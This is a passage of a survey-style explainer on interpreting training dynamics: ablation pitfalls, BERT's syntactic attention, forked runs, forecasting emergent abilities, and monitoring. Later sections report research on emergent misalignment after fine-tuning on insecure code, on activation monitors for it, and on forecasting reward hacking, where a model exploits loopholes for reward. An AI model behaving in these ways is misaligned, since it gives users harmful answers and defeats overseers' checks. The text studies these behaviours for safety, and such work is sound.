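Ablation is a common test in research on network internals, but Barez and colleagues note that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. It doesn't show that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. In Pythia 160M, for example, a head in layer 11 took over a job from another head late in training. Someone who ablated heads only in the finished model might credit the layer 11 head with an ability the model had long before that head took over. Ablation can also miss a mechanism that the model needed to learn an ability but not to keep it, because removing that mechanism from the finished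 model will have no effect.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened on the formation of syntactic attention structure in BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. In this structure, some attention heads specialise in grammatical links. When BERT predicts "nests" in "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may attend to "builds" and another to "ugly".

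Earlier researchers had found that removing such heads from a finished model does more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues considered this weak evidence that BERT needs them for grammar. The heads might be left over from an earlier stage of training and no longer useful, but so entangled with other components that the network can't recover from losing them.

The researchers trained BERT with three random seeds and tracked two scores. The attachment score measures how often the attention heads pick out a word's grammatical partner. The BLiMP score measures how often the model scores a grammatical sentence higher than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

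In every run, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attachment score jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise sharply later, while the loss was still falling. The single drop in the loss therefore spanned two events, a change inside the network and then a change in what it could do. Both events remained visible when the researchers used continuous measures instead of accuracy.

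This order suggests that the attention structure led to the grammatical ability, but some third change could have produced both. To test this, the researchers added a term to the loss:

L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps, and the loss excludes the added term. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

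| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure throughout, neither score showed a clear jump, and the final BLiMP score was lower. Their conclusion that BERT needs the structure to handle complex grammar is a little too strong. Guessing would score 0.5, so the suppressed model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing, and the gap between the two models is only about twice its standard error. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar.

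Loss would be a poor guide to these models' grammatical ability. The promoted model has a much higher loss than the suppressed one but a better BLiMP score.

The suppressed model's loss also dropped suddenly, at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention. Both loss curves have a steep drop, so someone who saw only the curves would see no sign that the mechanisms differed.

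The timing of the suppression also mattered. Brief suppression made the structure form sooner and more strongly, and slightly improved the loss at step 100,000, though this advantage faded with longer training. Suppressing the structure well past step 6,000 prevented the jump in the attachment score. The models turned out worst when the researchers lifted the penalty in the middle of the early drop.

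Grammatical partners are often close together, so the penalty may also have discouraged attention to nearby words in general. A useful control would penalise attention to words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated. If BLiMP scores fell just as much, the original experiment would be evidence about local attention rather than syntax.

### Forking a run

Separate training runs differ from the first step, which makes small effects hard to detect. In a forked run, researchers copy one checkpoint, continue training from it several times, and change one thing in some of the copies. Since all the copies share the same training history up to the fork, a consistent difference between the changed and unchanged copies must come from the change. Chen and colleagues' briefly suppressed models are in effect forks of the suppressed run, each branching off at a different step.

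Even unaltered copies develop differently if they see the remaining data in different orders, so each group needs several copies. Suppose a circuit forms between steps 9,800 and 10,300 in five unaltered copies. If it forms at step 10,200 in an altered copy, the change probably made no difference. If it forms at around step 14,000 in all five altered copies, the change almost certainly delayed it.

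The result also depends on when researchers fork the run. Barez and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Jonathan Frankle and others, who trained copies of a network from different checkpoints, varying the random noise. Copies that split early could end up with a loss barrier between them, while those that split later tended to be linearly connected. Other researchers found that poor data causes permanent deficits if it comes early in training, but not if it comes later. To test what causes a mechanism to form, researchers should therefore fork the run before the mechanism begins to form.

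### An imagined bump

Suppose a language model's training loss follows a smooth trend until step 40,000, falls 0.03 nats below the trend over the next 2,000 steps, and stays there. A researcher finds attention heads that match closing brackets to opening ones, and claims that the loss dropped because these heads formed.

Simple arithmetic might refute the claim that better bracket prediction explains the bump. If closing brackets make up 2% of tokens, their average loss would have to fall by 1.5 nats to explain the whole 0.03-nat bump. If that loss was 0.9 nats at step 40,000, better bracket prediction could explain at most 0.018 nats, because a loss can't go below zero.

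If the claim survives, the researcher should compare it with other explanations.

| Rival cause | Measurement that separates it from the claim | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Easier training batches | Loss on the same held-out text at every checkpoint | The held-out loss has no bump |
| A cut in the learning rate | Copies forked at step 39,000 that keep the old rate | The heads form, but the bump disappears |
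| Recovery from an earlier loss spike | Copies forked before the spike, with the data in a new order | Copies without a spike form the heads but have no bump |
| Another skill learned at the same time | Loss on each type of token | Most of the fall is on tokens other than brackets |
| A different way of predicting brackets | Ablation of the heads just after the bump | Bracket predictions get no worse |
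| Heads that formed earlier, with interference now removed | Attention patterns and ablations at earlier checkpoints | The complete circuit already exists at step 30,000 |

The same measurements help separate the rival explanations. Easier batches lower only the training loss. A cut in the learning rate should lower the held-out loss on most types of token, while a new skill should lower it on only a few. Recovery from a loss spike should restore predictions that the model got right before the spike. If the model had learned a different way to predict brackets, it could still predict them without the heads, whereas removing interference would make existing heads more useful.

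The ablation result could be misleading, because the model might have backup heads. The researcher could fork the run at step 35,000, penalise the bracket-matching attention pattern in five copies, and penalise an unrelated pattern equally strongly in five others. If the bump appears on time in both groups, even though the heads don't form in the first, the heads didn't cause it. If bracket predictions still improve on time in the first group, the bump may be a sign that the model has learned to match brackets, but not that it has formed this particular circuit.

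Finally, the researcher could predict the loss curve of a new run whose data has half as many brackets. If the new circuit lowers the loss on each bracket by the same amount as before, the bump in the training loss should be about half as large. A bump of the original size would count against the claim.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Developers who monitor a training run for safety can seldom run all these tests on every irregularity in the loss curve, and the changes they worry about may not cause one. Loss forecasts help them plan runs and notice faults, but a loss that matches its forecast isn't evidence that the model has gained no new capability or general tendency, such as deceiving users.

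Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast abilities that none of the available models had. They describe accuracy on a task as

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the accuracy of a model without the ability, and E is the loss below which accuracy starts to rise, at a rate set by A. Fine-tuning on the task raises E, so that weaker models begin to succeed. With D fine-tuning examples, the threshold is approximately

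E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

This is the paper's "emergence law". The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted the law's constants. They then extrapolated down to the few examples that fit in a prompt to predict a threshold for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the real one. For MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. For the other two tasks, they needed models trained with about half.

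The larger models already existed, so this was a test on held-out results. Snell and colleagues made one real forecast, that models like LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. They had no model that large to check it. Going from the largest LLaMA 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, to 325 billion corresponds to a fall in loss of only 0.15 nats, so an error of 0.1 nats would mean misjudging the size by a factor of two or three.

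The aggregate loss is useful here because models of different sizes performed similarly when their losses were equal. But the threshold comes from the fine-tuning experiments, not from the shape of the loss curve. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or merely brings out an ability that is already there, and even a perfect forecast would not show which of these happens. To forecast a dangerous ability this way, developers would also need suitable training examples and would have to train their models in that ability.

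### Misalignment that appears during fine-tuning

In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed close to normal until step 8 of 40 and then deteriorated sharply.

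A developer who watched only progress on the coding task would have seen little change when the misalignment appeared. However, the misalignment may have started earlier, at a level too low for the tests to detect. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a 2025 analysis by Arnold and Lörch, in which alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last. An average over all the changes would mostly hide the change in alignment.

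Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually increased as the fine-tuning loss on harmful data fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. A developer who already knows that a dataset causes misalignment could therefore use the loss to estimate how far the misalignment has gone. But the loss also falls on harmless datasets, so a falling curve can't show whether the dataset is harmful.

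In 2025, Edward Turner and others reported a sharp transition during this kind of fine-tuning. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested that report in *An Emergent Mirage* by training a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. During training, they tracked the gradient norm, which measures the overall steepness of the loss, and sudden turns in the direction the weights were moving.

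Both measures spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the researchers found no reliable link between such signals and misalignment. The direction of movement kept turning throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The researchers tested one model, mostly on one dataset, so their failure to reproduce the signal doesn't show that no such signal exists.

Their experiment also shows how the data can create a misleading transition. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and additional risky advice had little effect afterwards. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

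Measurements of activations may work better. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven alignment-related directions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets, their monitors missed 1.8% of the misaligned checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others.

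Those error rates are low, but most alarms could still be false if misalignment is rare. If 100 of 10,000 checkpoints were misaligned, the monitors would catch about 98 of them and raise about 198 false alarms. The monitors are also useful for detecting misalignment that has already appeared, but they don't forecast it.

### Has anyone predicted a transition in advance?

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for early warnings from network internals is retrospective. Researchers who already know when a change happened can search earlier checkpoints for any measurement that shifted first. If they try 40 independent measurements, each with a 10% chance of shifting shortly before the change for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one will look like a warning is over 98%.

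Much of the work on grokking has this weakness. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a sharp rise in curvature 600 to 1,600 steps before networks generalise. Artificially increasing the curvature didn't make them generalise sooner, so the rise may be a symptom rather than a cause. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues proposed using oscillations in the first few epochs of the learning curve to predict whether a network would grok later. Few studies try to forecast from the shape of the curve, but the oscillations wouldn't show which algorithm the network would learn.

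The formula that Aoyama and colleagues found for induction heads comes closer to a usable forecast, since it needs only the batch size and context size. Its predictions, in training tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values. But they fitted the formula to finished runs, and the correlation overstates its accuracy. The number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by the batch and context sizes, so the predicted and observed values both include these sizes, which varied widely between runs. Even a poor prediction of the step could therefore produce a high correlation. A better test would be to publish the predicted step before starting a run with a new combination of sizes.

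The survey's judgement has exceptions. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated before training which subspace a network's embeddings would move towards on several algebraic tasks. They also calculated the highest accuracy the network could reach without that subspace. When they removed it, accuracy stopped at the predicted maximum. The study combines advance prediction with an intervention on the mechanism, though only on small artificial tasks.

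*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts reward hacking in language models, in which a model exploits a loophole to earn a high reward without doing the intended task. The paper fits a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicts when hacks will make up half the answers of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe.

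The researchers then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems before training any models on them. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later, on average, than with four standard orderings. But the simulator tracks only how often the model gives correct, hacked or other answers, so its success provides no evidence about internal mechanisms. The simulator also depends on developers who can detect the hacks.

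Barez and colleagues describe another partial exception, persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Developers can compare fine-tuning data with these directions before training to flag data likely to produce an unwanted trait. This predicts which trait will change, but not when the change will happen.

The survey's judgement still holds for pretraining, because none of these studies predicted when a new mechanism would form in a language model and then trained the model to check. Even the much narrower problem of forecasting which passages a large model will memorise remains open, according to Biderman and colleagues.

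Developers can act on a measurement even if they can't forecast it. Barez and colleagues propose that developers choose a quantity to monitor, set an acceptable range before training, and intervene if the quantity leaves that range, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the data. They would then test the model again. The survey found no published system that does all of this at scale. Developers could also fork the run by continuing a few copies from the same checkpoint without the change, to learn whether the intervention made the difference.
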